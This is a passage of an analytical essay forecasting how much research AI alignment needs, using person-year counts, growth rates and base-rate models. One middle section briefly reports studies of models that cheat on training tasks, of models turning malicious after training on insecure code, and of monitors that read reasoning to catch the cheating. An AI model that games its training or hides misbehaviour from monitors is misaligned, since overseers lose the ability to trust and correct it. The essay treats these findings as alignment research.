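Roger concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety. Engineers had nearly finished making steam engines safe after 10,000 person-years, and few alignment researchers would say their own field is nearly finished. Even at 3,600 person-years, when the outline of a solution was visible but 75–88% of the work remained, steam safety looks slightly further along than Roger is comfortable claiming for alignment. But Roger feels that alignment is ahead of where rocketry was in 1954, and so expects it to need less work than Apollo. Roger guesses that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving aside laborious detailed work, and certainly not 40%.

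### How much the comparisons can bear

Most of the steam-engine figure is boiler inspection rather than research. Inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of its person-years, although the accompanying note gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would make 22,500 to 67,500 unless there were far fewer for most of the period. The inventors, physicists and safety engineers together did 2,600 to 9,500 person-years of work. By that measure, alignment has already received more research than steam safety ever did, which strengthens Roger's conclusion that alignment is the harder problem.

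The Apollo figure covers all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, not only safety work, because Roger found safety too hard to separate out. About 97% of it falls under NASA between 1958 and 1972. The United States was also hurrying for political reasons, and a slower programme might have needed fewer person-years, so 3.5 million is not a threshold in Cotton-Barratt's sense. Roger's main evidence that alignment is ahead of 1954 rocketry is that investors are betting heavily on people building and controlling AGI. But investors can make that bet because they expect capable AI to sell, whatever they think about alignment.

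Steam safety and Apollo are also famous because they succeeded. Projects that took as much work but did not succeed are missing from the scale, which makes the typical difficulty look lower than it is. Cotton-Barratt's examples of problems with unknown difficulty include economical fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, and a fairer sample would contain many like them. Nobody can estimate how difficulties are distributed from two completed projects that were both chosen for a diagram.

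Engineers also learned from accidents in developing the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* cites Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam vehicle without brakes in 1769 and reportedly drove it into a wall. Later engineers could add brakes, but if a superintelligent system escapes control the first time its alignment fails, researchers have to do the equivalent work without learning from that failure. One commenter replied that Olah's scale already allows for this, because it measures total effort however people spend it. If so, the objection suggests placing alignment further along the scale rather than rejecting the comparison.

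P versus NP fits worst on a scale measured in person-years. Roger guesses that it will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, and calls the guess very arbitrary. That would be about as much work as steam safety and far less than Apollo, but Olah's diagram places it beyond both. Roger's explanation is that the far end of the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that money and staff can't reliably produce.

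Alignment would belong there if most current research won't apply to superintelligence and the missing insight lies in some abstract subject that few people study. The relevant total would then be much smaller than 10,000 person-years. If 5% of past work was relevant to the missing idea, the field would have put only 500 person-years into finding it, and even the forecaster with a log-uniform prior and a median of 1,000 would have given a 58% chance of failure. Roger doubts this, arguing that safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precaution, but can't rule it out.

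Recent events show that effort can be a poor measure of progress on such problems. Roger cited work on the permanent and the determinant as one of two hopeful routes to P versus NP. These are similar formulas that each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently, but since the late 1970s mathematicians had conjectured that no comparably efficient method exists for the permanent. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any power of the grid's size.

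Complexity theorists had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P versus NP, which remains open. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026) reports Oxford researcher Varun Kanade's view that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. VP ≠ VNP had been a conjecture for over four decades and was proved within months of Roger's estimate, while the human person-years spent on P versus NP can hardly have changed. A forecaster who tracked only those person-years would not have anticipated the proof. Even now, nobody can say what fraction of the work needed to settle P versus NP the proof completes.

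### Is alignment 10% done?

The same difficulty affects the estimate for alignment. Taken literally, if 10,000 person-years have completed 10% of the work, the total needed is 100,000 person-years, and if they have completed 20%, it is 50,000. Uncertainty about past work widens the range to between 18,000 and 270,000. Roger uses the fraction this way, so a 2.5-fold increase in cumulative effort takes the field from 10% to 25%. This assumes that each person-year completes an equal share of the problem.

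Roger based his percentages on a survey of research results, especially those since 2022, rather than on the effort totals. For example, researchers discovered in February 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave maliciously in general, and by June several teams had explained the effect and found ways to reverse it. In one study of models that cheat on their training tasks, monitors that read a model's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for monitors that saw only its actions. When a reader of the essay objected that a modern person-year achieves more than a nineteenth-century one, Roger answered that the 10% guess already reflects modern productivity, since it rests mainly on the last five years. The objection still applies to his comparison with steam engines.

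There is real evidence of recent progress, but what it implies about the remaining work depends on whether the solved parts of the problem resemble the unsolved ones. Hubinger (2025), who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that they don't. Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but says researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. In those versions, people could still check what the models did, and misalignment tended to show in the models' written reasoning.

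At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance that a model's initial training on text would cause catastrophic misalignment, and a 20–25% chance that training models to pursue long-term goals in the real world would cause it. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%. The second risk remained mostly untested because companies had done little training of that kind. On this view, the field has little evidence against alignment being a problem the size of the Apollo program.

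Cotton-Barratt points out that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one sub-problem, so that solving the others hardly helps. If Hubinger is right, alignment has that structure, and counting solved sub-problems overstates how much of the work is done.

Roger's firmer claim, that alignment is not yet 40% done, fits the threshold model better. It puts *D* above 25,000 person-years instead of 10,000. With an upper limit of 10 million, the median rises from 316,000 to 500,000, and alignment has no chance of being solved in the next 15,000 person-years. Accepting the 10–20% guess as well would bring *D* down to between 50,000 and 100,000. After 10,000 person-years of failure, the log-uniform prior gives that range only a 10% chance. Nearly all the confidence in it therefore has to come from Roger's reading of the research, and Hubinger, looking at much the same research, could not rule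 out a problem dozens of times larger.

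## What each count implies about the time remaining

The same three inputs are enough to compare all the counts. Suppose alignment research began in 2001, has taken 10,000 person-years so far, and grows by 21% a year. The date and the total come from *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, and the growth rate is that of technical staff at dedicated safety organisations from 2010 to 2025.

If staff and cumulative effort both grow at that rate, total work after *t* years is 10,000 × 1.21^*t*. It passes 12,000 person-years after one year, 25,900 after five and 67,000 after ten. This growth implies that the field currently does 10,000 × ln(1.21), or about 1,900, person-years of work a year.

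### Five calculations

Under the calendar count, the estimate depends only on the field's age. The field is 25 years old, so the median further wait for a solution is 25 years, and the chance of a solution within five years is 1 − 25/30, or 17%.

The absolute effort count does not depend on age and gives an even chance of success by the time total work doubles. If total work grows 21% a year, doubling takes 0.693/0.191, or 3.6 years. After five years the total is 2.59 times its current size, so the chance of a solution by then is 1 − 1/2.59, or 61%.

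Both of those calculations use the time-invariant rule, which Sevilla and Erdil warn against when people had good reason to expect a long wait. A forecaster who expected a long wait can add a prior median, for example 100,000 person-years. With one virtual success, this sets the first-trial probability at about one in 100,000 per person-year. The chance that the problem is still unsolved when total work reaches *N*′ is then 110,000/(100,000 + *N*′). This chance falls to one half at 120,000 person-years, which is 12 times today's total and takes 13 years to reach. After five years, total work is 25,900 person-years and the chance of a solution is 13%.

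A log-uniform prior needs an upper limit instead of a median. One candidate is the 3.5 million person-years that went into rocketry through Apollo, since Roger thinks alignment will probably take less work than that. This limit is 350 times the work done so far, and ln 350 is 5.86. Each year of 21% growth adds 0.191 to the log of total work, which is 3.3% of 5.86. The chance of a solution therefore rises by 3.3 percentage points a year, to 16% after five years and about 50% after 15. It reaches 100% after 31 years, though that result is only as reliable as the limit. Davidson recommends this kind of prior only to people who trust their upper limit.

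The proportional count requires a starting amount of work. If that is one person-year, the field has gone through 13.3 doublings to reach 10,000, so it has an even chance of needing more than 13.3 further doublings. Those would take 48 years and bring the total to 100 million person-years. Five years of growth would add 1.4 doublings, so the chance of a solution in that time is 1.4/(13.3 + 1.4), or 9%.

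| Count | Median further wait | Within five years | Within 20 years | Chance that alignment needs more work than Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 25 years | 17% | 44% | 45% |
| Absolute effort | 3.6 years | 61% | 98% | 0.3% |
| Absolute effort, prior median of 100,000 person-years | 13 years | 13% | 80% | 3% |
| Log-uniform up to 3.5 million person-years | 15 years | 16% | 65% | 0%, by assumption |
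| Proportional effort, from one person-year | 48 years | 9% | 29% | 61% |

These numbers follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. The formula yields 3.6 years for a growth rate of 21%, but that result alone is not a reason to expect alignment in that time.

The last column shows what each count assumes about the size of the problem. The plain absolute count gives a one in 350 chance that alignment is a bigger job than Apollo. Few people who have thought about the problem would be that confident that alignment is the smaller job, and Roger isn't. The calendar count puts the chance near one half, provided that growth continues for the 31 years that much work would take. Someone with a view on how alignment compares with Apollo therefore has a reason to prefer some rows to others.

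The choice of count matters a great deal for planning. Roger assumes that perhaps 5 to 20 years remain to solve alignment. The chance of success ranges from 9% to 61% over 5 years and from 29% to 98% over 20 years.

Two counts can give the same median wait but very different chances of an early solution. With a prior median of 1.15 million person-years, the absolute count would give the same 25-year median wait as the calendar count, but the chance of a solution within five years would be only 1.4%, compared with 17% under the calendar count.

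### Changing the prior

Under the absolute count, the prior median is the most important input once it is well above the work already done. A prior median of 1,000 person-years gives a wait of 3.9 years, about the same as having no prior view. The wait is 5.8 years at 10,000 person-years, 13 at 100,000, and 24 at one million. From there, each tenfold increase in the prior median adds about 12 years, because total work growing at 21% a year takes that long to multiply by ten. Under the log-uniform prior, a tenfold higher limit adds half as much, six years, to the median wait.

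The calendar count changes even more when the forecaster adds a judgement of difficulty. Davidson's central first-trial probability for AGI was 1/300 a year. Using it for alignment would raise the median wait from 25 years to 324 and lower the chance of a solution within five years to 1.5%.

Under the time-invariant rule, using half a virtual success instead of one means the relevant quantity must quadruple, rather than double, before the chance of a solution reaches 50%. This raises the median wait to 75 years under the calendar count, 7.3 years under the absolute count and 145 years under the proportional count.

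Davidson notes that forecasters may also be able to tell from the state of AI research that AGI will not arrive before a certain date. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6% when he also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

The same adjustment greatly changes the estimates for alignment. If Roger is right that the work is not yet 40% done, alignment can't be solved before total work reaches 25,000 person-years, which takes 4.8 years at 21% growth. Nearly all of the five-year chances in the table, including the 61%, would then be close to zero. If nobody solves alignment in the next five years, the median wait, measured from today, becomes 8.6 years under the absolute count, 14 with the prior median of 100,000, 18 with the log-uniform prior, 35 under the calendar count and 58 under the proportional count.

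### Freezing staff or hiring faster

In the next table, past work stays at 10,000 person-years and current work at 1,900 person-years a year, and only the future growth rate of staffing varies. Each cell gives the median wait for a solution, followed by the chance of a solution within five years.

| Count | Staffing frozen | 21% growth | 35% growth | 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 25 years, 17% | 25 years, 17% | 25 years, 17% | 25 years, 17% |
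| Absolute effort | 5.2 years, 49% | 3.6 years, 61% | 3.2 years, 69% | 2.8 years, 76% |
| Absolute effort, prior median of 100,000 | 58 years, 8% | 13 years, 13% | 9.7 years, 17% | 7.9 years, 22% |
| Log-uniform up to 3.5 million | 93 years, 11% | 15 years, 16% | 11 years, 20% | 9 years, 24% |
| Proportional effort, from one person-year | 52,000 years, 7% | 48 years, 9% | 32 years, 11% | 25 years, 13% |

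Under the plain absolute count, a hiring freeze adds less than two years to the median. Half of the probability falls within the next 10,000 person-years of work, which the present staff could do in 5.2 years. Under the effort counts in the other rows, the halfway point is at least 12 times past work. The present staff would need decades or longer to do that much, so hiring matters most to people who think alignment is hard.

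The 52,000-year figure is how long 1,900 people would take to do 100 million person-years of work. Even the 48-year figure depends on extraordinary growth, because by then the field would employ 19 million people. If growth stopped at 100,000 people, the median wait under the proportional count would be about 1,000 years. The other medians in the 21% column would stay the same. The calendar count doesn't depend on staffing, and the field would reach the rest before it grew to 100,000 people.

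The chances within five years move much less than the medians, because even fast growth takes time to accumulate work.

### Why 50% growth only quadruples the total

Roger proposes raising the field's growth from about 20% a year to 50% and keeping it there. After five years the workforce would be 7.6 times its present size (1.5^5), but the total work done would be only about four times what it is now.

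The new staff would do about 2,400, 3,500, 5,300, 7,900 and 11,900 person-years of work over the five years, or 31,000 in all. Adding the existing 10,000 gives 41,000. More than a third of the new work comes in the fifth year because most of the new people have only just arrived by then. With growth at 21%, the total after five years would be 25,900, so the faster hiring adds about 15,000 person-years.

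If the field had been growing by 50% a year all along, its total would also rise 7.6-fold in five years. After a sudden acceleration, the total still includes all the work done at the slower pace, so even at the end of the five years it would be growing by only about 42% a year.

In the 35% scenario too, a forecaster has to decide whether the higher growth rate applies to the past or only to the future. If the workforce starts growing at 35% a year today, the median under the absolute count falls from 3.6 years to 3.2. If cumulative effort has already been growing at that rate for years, the median falls to 2.3 years, because 10,000 person-years of past work would then imply a current workforce of 3,000 instead of 1,900.

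Roger guesses that alignment is 10% done, or 20% without the most laborious work, and calculates that a fourfold increase would bring it to 40% or 80%. If the total is fixed, as his calculation assumes, the field would finish a 50,000 person-year problem in 5.6 years and a 100,000 person-year problem in 7.4, compared with 8.4 and 12 years at 21% growth. To finish within five years, the field would have to grow about 62% a year for the smaller problem and slightly more than double every year for the larger one.

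The field has enough applicants to grow faster. Applications to the MATS training programme rose from 460 for the summer of 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later. At MARS, another research training programme, they rose from 319 for January 2025 to 658 for December 2025. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, estimates that its applications have grown by 40% to 70% a year over the longer run, compared with about 25% for the field.

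Roger thinks that a lack of funding, rather than of candidates or mentors, holds the field back, and points out that some technology startups grow by 50% a year or more for several years. The large increase in funding expected for 2026 should test this. But hiring managers have complained of a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise beginners, which money can't fix quickly.

### Whether the inputs fit together

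The 21% growth rate and the 10,000 person-years describe different groups of people. The growth rate comes from a headcount of technical staff at dedicated safety organisations, which put the total at 604 FTEs in 2025. If that workforce had always grown by 21% a year, it would have done about 3,200 person-years of work in total (604/0.191).

That leaves nearly 7,000 person-years unexplained. The field is unlikely to have been so much larger in the past, relative to its present size, than steady growth implies. 10,000 person-years since 2001 is an average of 400 people a year, and only a handful did this work in the early 2000s. Faster growth would widen the gap, since a workforce that had grown by 37% a year to reach 604 would have done only 1,900 person-years.

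The better explanation is that the 10,000 figure uses a wider definition, which includes part-time, academic and independent researchers. If this group has grown by 21% a year, the figure implies about 1,900 people's worth of work a year, three times the headcount at dedicated organisations. That growth rate is uncertain. Roger reports getting a similar estimate from the language model Claude, but that is weak evidence.

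A forecaster who counted past work under the wide definition and current staff under the narrow one would get a misleading answer. Dividing 10,000 by 604 gives an effort-weighted age of 16.6 years instead of 5.2. Under the absolute count, that mismatch alone would raise the median wait from 3.6 years to 7.5 and lower the chance of a solution within five years from 61% to 34%.

When both figures come from the same census, the time remaining under the absolute count doesn't depend on the size of the total. It is 3.6 years whether the total is 3,200 person-years or 10,000, and it would be the same anywhere in Roger's range of 3,600 to 27,000.

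The other effort counts do depend on the total amount of past work, but in different directions. Raising that total from the bottom of its range to the top shortens the median wait from 18 years to 9 with a prior median of 100,000, and from 18 to 13 with the log-uniform prior. In both cases the forecaster set the difficulty separately, so more past work means the field has already done more of the work needed. Under the proportional count, the same change lengthens the median wait from 43 years to 54, because more past work means more failed trials.

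### When the count begins

The start date hardly affects the estimate from the absolute count. If the 21% growth had begun from nothing in 2010 instead of 2001, the median wait would be 3.5 years instead of 3.6, because a growing field does little of its total work in the early years. The later start changes the calendar estimate more, since it removes nine of the 25 years counted. The median wait falls to 16 years, and the chance of a solution within five years rises from 17% to 24%.

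The proportional count depends less on the date itself than on how much relevant work people had already done by then.

| Work done before the count begins | Median further wait | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One person-month | 61 years | 8% |
| One person-year | 48 years | 9% |
| Ten person-years | 36 years | 12% |
| 85 person-years | 25 years | 17% |
| 100 person-years | 24 years | 17% |

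Each tenfold increase in the starting stock lowers the median by 12 years. Going from one person-year to ten is 3.3 doublings, the same as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a disagreement about nine person-years of work in the distant past matters as much as a disagreement about 9,000 recent ones. Nobody can say whether earlier work in logic, economics or control theory amounted to one relevant person-year by 2001 or to a hundred. Choosing one person-year because it is a round number is also arbitrary, much like choosing the length of a trial in Laplace's rule.

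The 85 person-years in the table are what the field would have started with if it had grown by 21% a year throughout. The proportional count would then match the calendar count, as it always does under steady growth. But a field that went from one person-year to 10,000 in 25 years grew by an average of 45% a year. The 48-year median therefore depends on growth having slowed sharply, from a doubling every 1.9 years to one every 3.6. Anyone who thinks the faster growth will continue should expect the same 25-year wait as under the calendar count.

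### Counting papers or dollars instead

The absolute count looks absurd when applied to safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences. The conferences published 585 safety papers from 2019 to the end of 2024, and the total reached 1,329 by the end of 2025. It has roughly doubled every year over that period.

If each paper is a trial and the doubling continues, the median wait is one year. The chance of a solution is 97% within five years and 99.9% within ten. Adding 1,000 earlier papers and reports that the conference count leaves out would raise the median wait to only about 1.5 years.

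That result does not account for the difficulty of alignment. Under steady growth, the wait implied by the plain absolute count depends only on the growth rate of whatever the forecaster counts. Part of the shorter wait therefore reflects larger conferences and new publishing habits rather than more research.

If the number of safety papers doubles every year, making alignment ten times harder adds only about 3.3 years to the wait. Someone who believed at the outset that alignment would take a million conference papers would therefore still get a median wait of just under ten years. But the doubling can't last that long, because by 2029 the three conferences would be accepting about 12,000 safety papers a year, nearly as many as they accepted on all topics in 2025.

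The proportional count is much less sensitive to the change of unit. Starting from one paper, the total has doubled 10.4 times. If it doubles every year, the median wait is about ten years, with a 32% chance of a solution within five. That wait is still far shorter than the 48 years the proportional count gives for person-years.

Counting dollars leads to a similar problem. Funders had given roughly $1 billion by the end of 2025, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected another $1.8 billion in 2026. If each dollar counts as one trial, the chance of solving alignment during 2026 was 1 − 1/2.8, or 64%. Less than a month of the year is left, and nobody has solved it. Much of that money will pay for work in later years, and the 2026 figure covers more than alignment, so the calculation doesn't fairly measure one year of research.

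The recent past offers a rough test of all these counts. Suppose a forecaster had used each one six years ago, with the same assumptions. The table shows the probability the forecaster would have given to alignment still being unsolved now, or at the end of 2025 for the count of papers.

| Count | Chance of six more years without a solution |
|---|---|
| Absolute effort, prior median of 100,000 person-years | 94% |
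| Proportional effort, from one person-year | 88% |
| Log-uniform up to 3.5 million person-years | 84% |
| Calendar | 76% |
| Absolute effort | 32% |
| Papers, each as one trial | 0.7% |

Six years of failure are strong evidence against treating each paper as an equal trial with no prior view of difficulty. They favour the calendar count over the plain absolute count by only 2.4 to 1, which good reasons for counting person-years could easily outweigh. Adding a prior median of 100,000 person-years raises the probability of six years of failure under the absolute count from 32% to 94%, so the plain count's poor result is evidence against its optimistic prior rather than against counting person-years.

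## Whether researcher-years add up

The absolute count assumes that every researcher-year has the same chance of success, regardless of who does the work, what they work on and how many colleagues they have. In reality, the chance depends on all three. But under steady growth the median wait is the time that cumulative effort takes to double, so these differences matter to the plain absolute count only if they change how fast useful effort accumulates.

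### Duplicated work

When two teams try the same idea in the same year, the second adds little. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it with an exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1. (This is not the λ used earlier for the chance of success per researcher-year.) If *E* people work on a problem in a given year, their useful output is proportional to *E*^λ. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people get only twice as much done.

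*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds the exponent to the Jones model, so progress depends on the sum of *E*^λ over all past years. This sum replaces *N* in the forecast. If staff grow at a continuous rate *g*, the sum grows at λ*g*. With λ at 0.5, 21% growth acts like 10% growth. The doubling time rises from 3.6 years to 7.3, and the chance of solving alignment within five years falls from 61% to 38%.

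If λ is zero, *E*^λ equals 1 however many people there are, so every year counts the same. Changing λ can therefore produce the absolute count, the calendar count, or anything in between.

| λ | 21% growth acts like | Median wait if growth had no starting date | Median wait if the field began in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (absolute count) | 21% | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.75 | 15% | 4.8 years | 4.7 years |
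| 0.5 | 10% | 7.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.4 | 8% | 9.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 0.2 | 4% | 18 years | 13 years |
| 0 (calendar count) | 0% | never reached | 25 years |

The starting date matters more when λ is low, because the early years, with few researchers, then make up more of the total.

Published estimates of λ are mostly low. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the estimates in the economics literature and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research effort by labour. Forecasters often choose higher values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses 0.75.

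The individual estimates are shaky. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found a λ of 0.39 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.08. This is their most precise estimate, but they measured effort by the number of tests run on the program per day, not the number of people working on it. For productivity in the whole US economy, they found a λ of 1.33, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive. The standard error was about 0.8, so the data can't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

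The US estimate is so imprecise because research effort and productivity both grew smoothly. Their correlation was 0.974, so the 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ as three independent observations. Alignment's workforce has also grown fairly smoothly, and the field lacks an agreed measure of output, so forecasters have to use estimates of λ from fields that may be quite different.

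Duplication is also not inevitable. If each of 1,900 researchers had an independent one in 100,000 chance of finding the solution in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1.88%, close to the 1.9% sum of their individual chances. Overlap causes serious losses only when researchers crowd into the same few approaches. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found that papers per author rise very slightly as the number of authors grows in physics, mathematics and economics. This is only weak evidence against large losses from crowding, because two teams that make the same discovery can each publish a paper.

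Duplication doesn't change the proportional count as Davidson calibrated it, because the duplication exponent reduces AI's growth rate and the typical field's by the same factor. His forecast depends on the ratio between the two rates.

Forecasts based on spending depend heavily on λ, the exponent that converts research labour into useful work. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4 for software researchers and multiplies it by 0.35, because research labour rises less than proportionally with budgets. This gives an exponent of 0.14 on spending. If that applied to alignment, the expected rise in grants from $550 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026 would increase the year's useful work by only 18%.

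Researchers also share equipment, such as computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as depending on both labour and computing power. If the two are complements, doubling the number of researchers without doubling the computing power gives less than twice the effort, even when nobody repeats anyone else's work.

### Work that takes time however many people do it

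Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. In his experience, people capable of leading research each start in a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's work. He thinks assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one of them twice as fast, but not much more. He has tried and failed to get several such people to lead research in the same direction.

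He illustrates this with a deliberately crude case in which every leading researcher has a vision that would succeed after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first of them started, no matter how many others join. If the first started in 2001, it would arrive in 2031.

This is almost the opposite of duplication, since people who all work on different things aren't repeating each other. It also depends on every path taking equally long. Soares accepts that real paths differ and that extra people therefore help a little. How much they help depends on how the lengths vary. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, so that some are very short, the first of *k* researchers to finish takes 30/*k* years on average. Researcher-years then add up exactly, and the absolute count is right. If the lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40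 years, the first of four researchers who start together finishes in 24 years on average, and the first of 99 in 20.2. Someone who joins in 2026 can't finish before 2046, by which time everyone who started in 2001 will have finished.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a newcomer has a real chance of solving alignment quickly. That is plausible if the solution is a single idea, but not if it requires a long series of experiments, each building on the last.

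A forecast can allow for both possibilities by requiring enough total effort and enough serial time, meaning years of work that have to happen one after another. If the two requirements are independent, the chance that the problem is solved by a given date is the chance that effort is sufficient by then multiplied by the chance that time is. As an example, take a prior median of 100,000 person-years for the effort and 30 years for the serial time. After *N* person-years and *T* years, the chance of a solution is

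*N*/(100,000 + *N*) × *T*/(30 + *T*).

After 10,000 person-years of research over 25 years, the chance that alignment has been solved is 9% for the effort requirement times 45% for the time requirement, or 4%. After five more years of 21% growth, it is 21% × 50%, or 10%. Given that nobody has solved alignment yet, the chance of a solution in those five years is 6.4%, about half the 13% from the effort requirement alone. Adding the time requirement also changes the median wait.

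| Future staffing | Median wait if only effort matters | Median wait if serial time matters too |
|---|---|---|
| 21% growth | 13 years | 21 years |
| 50% growth | 7.9 years | 14 years |
| Unlimited staff from tomorrow | none | 7.6 years |

Faster hiring still saves several years, because the field probably now lacks research effort as well as time. But no amount of hiring can bring the median below 7.6 years.

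Because effort grows exponentially and calendar time does not, time eventually becomes the main constraint. If alignment is still unsolved after 30 more years of 21% growth, there is a 94% chance that too little serial time is at least part of the reason. Once effort is certain to be sufficient, the chance that the problem stays open for another *t* years is (30 + *T*)/(30 + *T* + *t*). This is the calendar count with a judgement about difficulty added, and it approaches the plain calendar count when *T* is much larger than 30, so counting calendar years is right for a field that already has more people than it can use.

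Some cases fall in between, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an extreme one, in which researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments that must run one after another. The speed of progress then rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so doubling them from 1,900 to 3,800 increases it by only 9%. This is close to Davidson's within-year count.

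Davidson also tested what happens when AGI requires several steps in sequence, each of unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, so requiring sequential steps lowered the chances in the early decades and raised them later. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtook that of his ordinary model after about 50 years, and from then on the two agreed to within a factor of about two. This reassured him about AGI, which people had been working on for 64 years by 2020. Alignment research has been going for only 25 years, so a forecast that ignores sequence may still be too optimistic.

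Research on how fields grow gives some support to measuring progress by effort instead of calendar years. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) examined nine fields and found that the total number of articles follows a simple power law in the total number of authors, although both follow more complicated paths over time. But the paper measured publication, and a field can publish steadily while everyone waits for a result that takes ten years.

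### Work that doesn't bear on the problem

Many people in the field think most current alignment research won't help with superintelligence. Much of it relies on people judging whether a model has behaved well, which they can't do reliably once the model's work is too complex for them to follow. Others think the total useful effort is much larger than the dedicated field's. Academics and companies study robustness and how models work internally for their own reasons, and some of that work may transfer to more capable systems.

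These views imply very different totals but can lead to the same forecast. If the share of irrelevant work is constant, it reduces past and future effort by the same factor and cancels out, as a constant undercount does. Someone who thinks 5% of the work matters and someone who thinks 80% does should both get a median wait of 3.6 years from the plain absolute count.

If the relevant share of a field's effort changes, relevant effort grows at a different rate from the field. A field growing 21% a year becomes 6.7 times as large in ten years. If the relevant share falls steadily from 50% to 10% in that time, relevant effort grows by 35%, or 3% a year, and at that rate takes 23 years to double. If the share rises steadily from 10% to 50%, relevant effort grows by 42% a year and doubles about every two years.

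The share of relevant research could fall if newcomers prefer problems that are easy to publish on or useful for today's products. It could rise if the early work was too abstract to apply to the systems companies eventually built. A forecaster with an opinion on relevance should therefore ask how the share has changed, which is harder to judge than whether most papers look useful now.

The same principle applies to work outside dedicated organisations. The field does 1,900 person-years of work a year, about 600 of them at dedicated organisations. If each of the others is worth a fifth as much, the weighted total is about 860, and dedicated organisations contribute 70% of it. The one-fifth weight affects the plain absolute forecast only if the two groups grow at different rates.

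Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, narrow measures of effort can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. For computer chess, a narrow measure could count the people working on the best programs, and a broad one could count everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow count of safety papers has likewise grown faster than the broad one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a narrow definition risks leaving out neighbouring fields that also drive progress, while a broad one risks including labour that doesn't.

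The relevance of past work matters more to someone with a definite view of how difficult alignment is. If they expect it to need 100,000 person-years of relevant work and only 5% of past work qualifies, the field has done 500 of those person-years instead of 10,000, and the median wait rises from 13 years to 28.

The trials are also less independent because thousands of researcher-years could prove irrelevant together if superintelligent systems turn out to work very differently from current ones. Past failures would then be weak evidence about the new problem, and the plain absolute count would restart from a very small total with a large workforce already in place. The resulting forecast would be success within months, which is too optimistic in the same way as the time-invariant rule's forecasts at the start of any project.

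### Beginners, experts and people in between

Researchers differ greatly in what they achieve. Tadepalli objects that the Jones model measures research in a single unit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

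Unequal ability affects the plain absolute forecast only when growth changes the mix of researchers. If 5% of researchers always do most of the useful work, their number grows as fast as everyone else's, and the inequality cancels out, as a constant share of irrelevant work does. But if a field of 100 experts, each doing as much useful work as ten beginners, hires 600 beginners, its headcount becomes seven times as large while the amount of useful work rises by only 60%.

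But beginners gain experience, and the share of experienced people stays constant when a field grows steadily. If nobody leaves, 39% of the people in a field that has always grown at 21% a year have at least five years' experience, which means 1.6 less-experienced people for every experienced one. At a steady 50% a year, the share is only 13%, and the ratio is 6.6 to one. Average quality therefore falls when growth speeds up, which is also when a headcount looks most encouraging.

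The field already seems short of experienced people. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before quality suffered, so organisations mainly hired people who needed little supervision. Some also found that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to show who could work independently, which is another reason not to count fellows' research time at full value.

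If beginners are useful only when someone supervises them, useful effort can't keep growing faster than the number of supervisors. If the number of supervisors grew 10% a year, the median wait under the absolute count would be 7.3 years, no matter how many people applied.

Tadepalli's alternative to the Jones model gives another way to estimate the limit. He divides AI research into tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can. The same equations can describe beginners and experts. If beginners can do a share α of the tasks, an unlimited supply of them multiplies the experts' output by at most

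(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ. With that value, beginners who can do half the tasks could raise output up to sixfold, and beginners who can do a fifth could raise it by at most 77%. He chose the value for people and computers, so these figures are only illustrative. But they do show why a beginner can be very useful in a small team and nearly useless in a team that already has hundreds.

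In the other direction, later researchers have better tools, clearer questions and much more capable AI systems to experiment on. If these advantages make a researcher-year 5% more productive each year, useful effort grows at 27% a year instead of 21%, and the median wait falls to 2.9 years.

All the adjustments can go into one growth rate. If the relevant share changes at a rate *s*′ and the average value of a researcher-year at a rate *q*, useful effort grows at

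λ(*g* + *s*′) + *q*.

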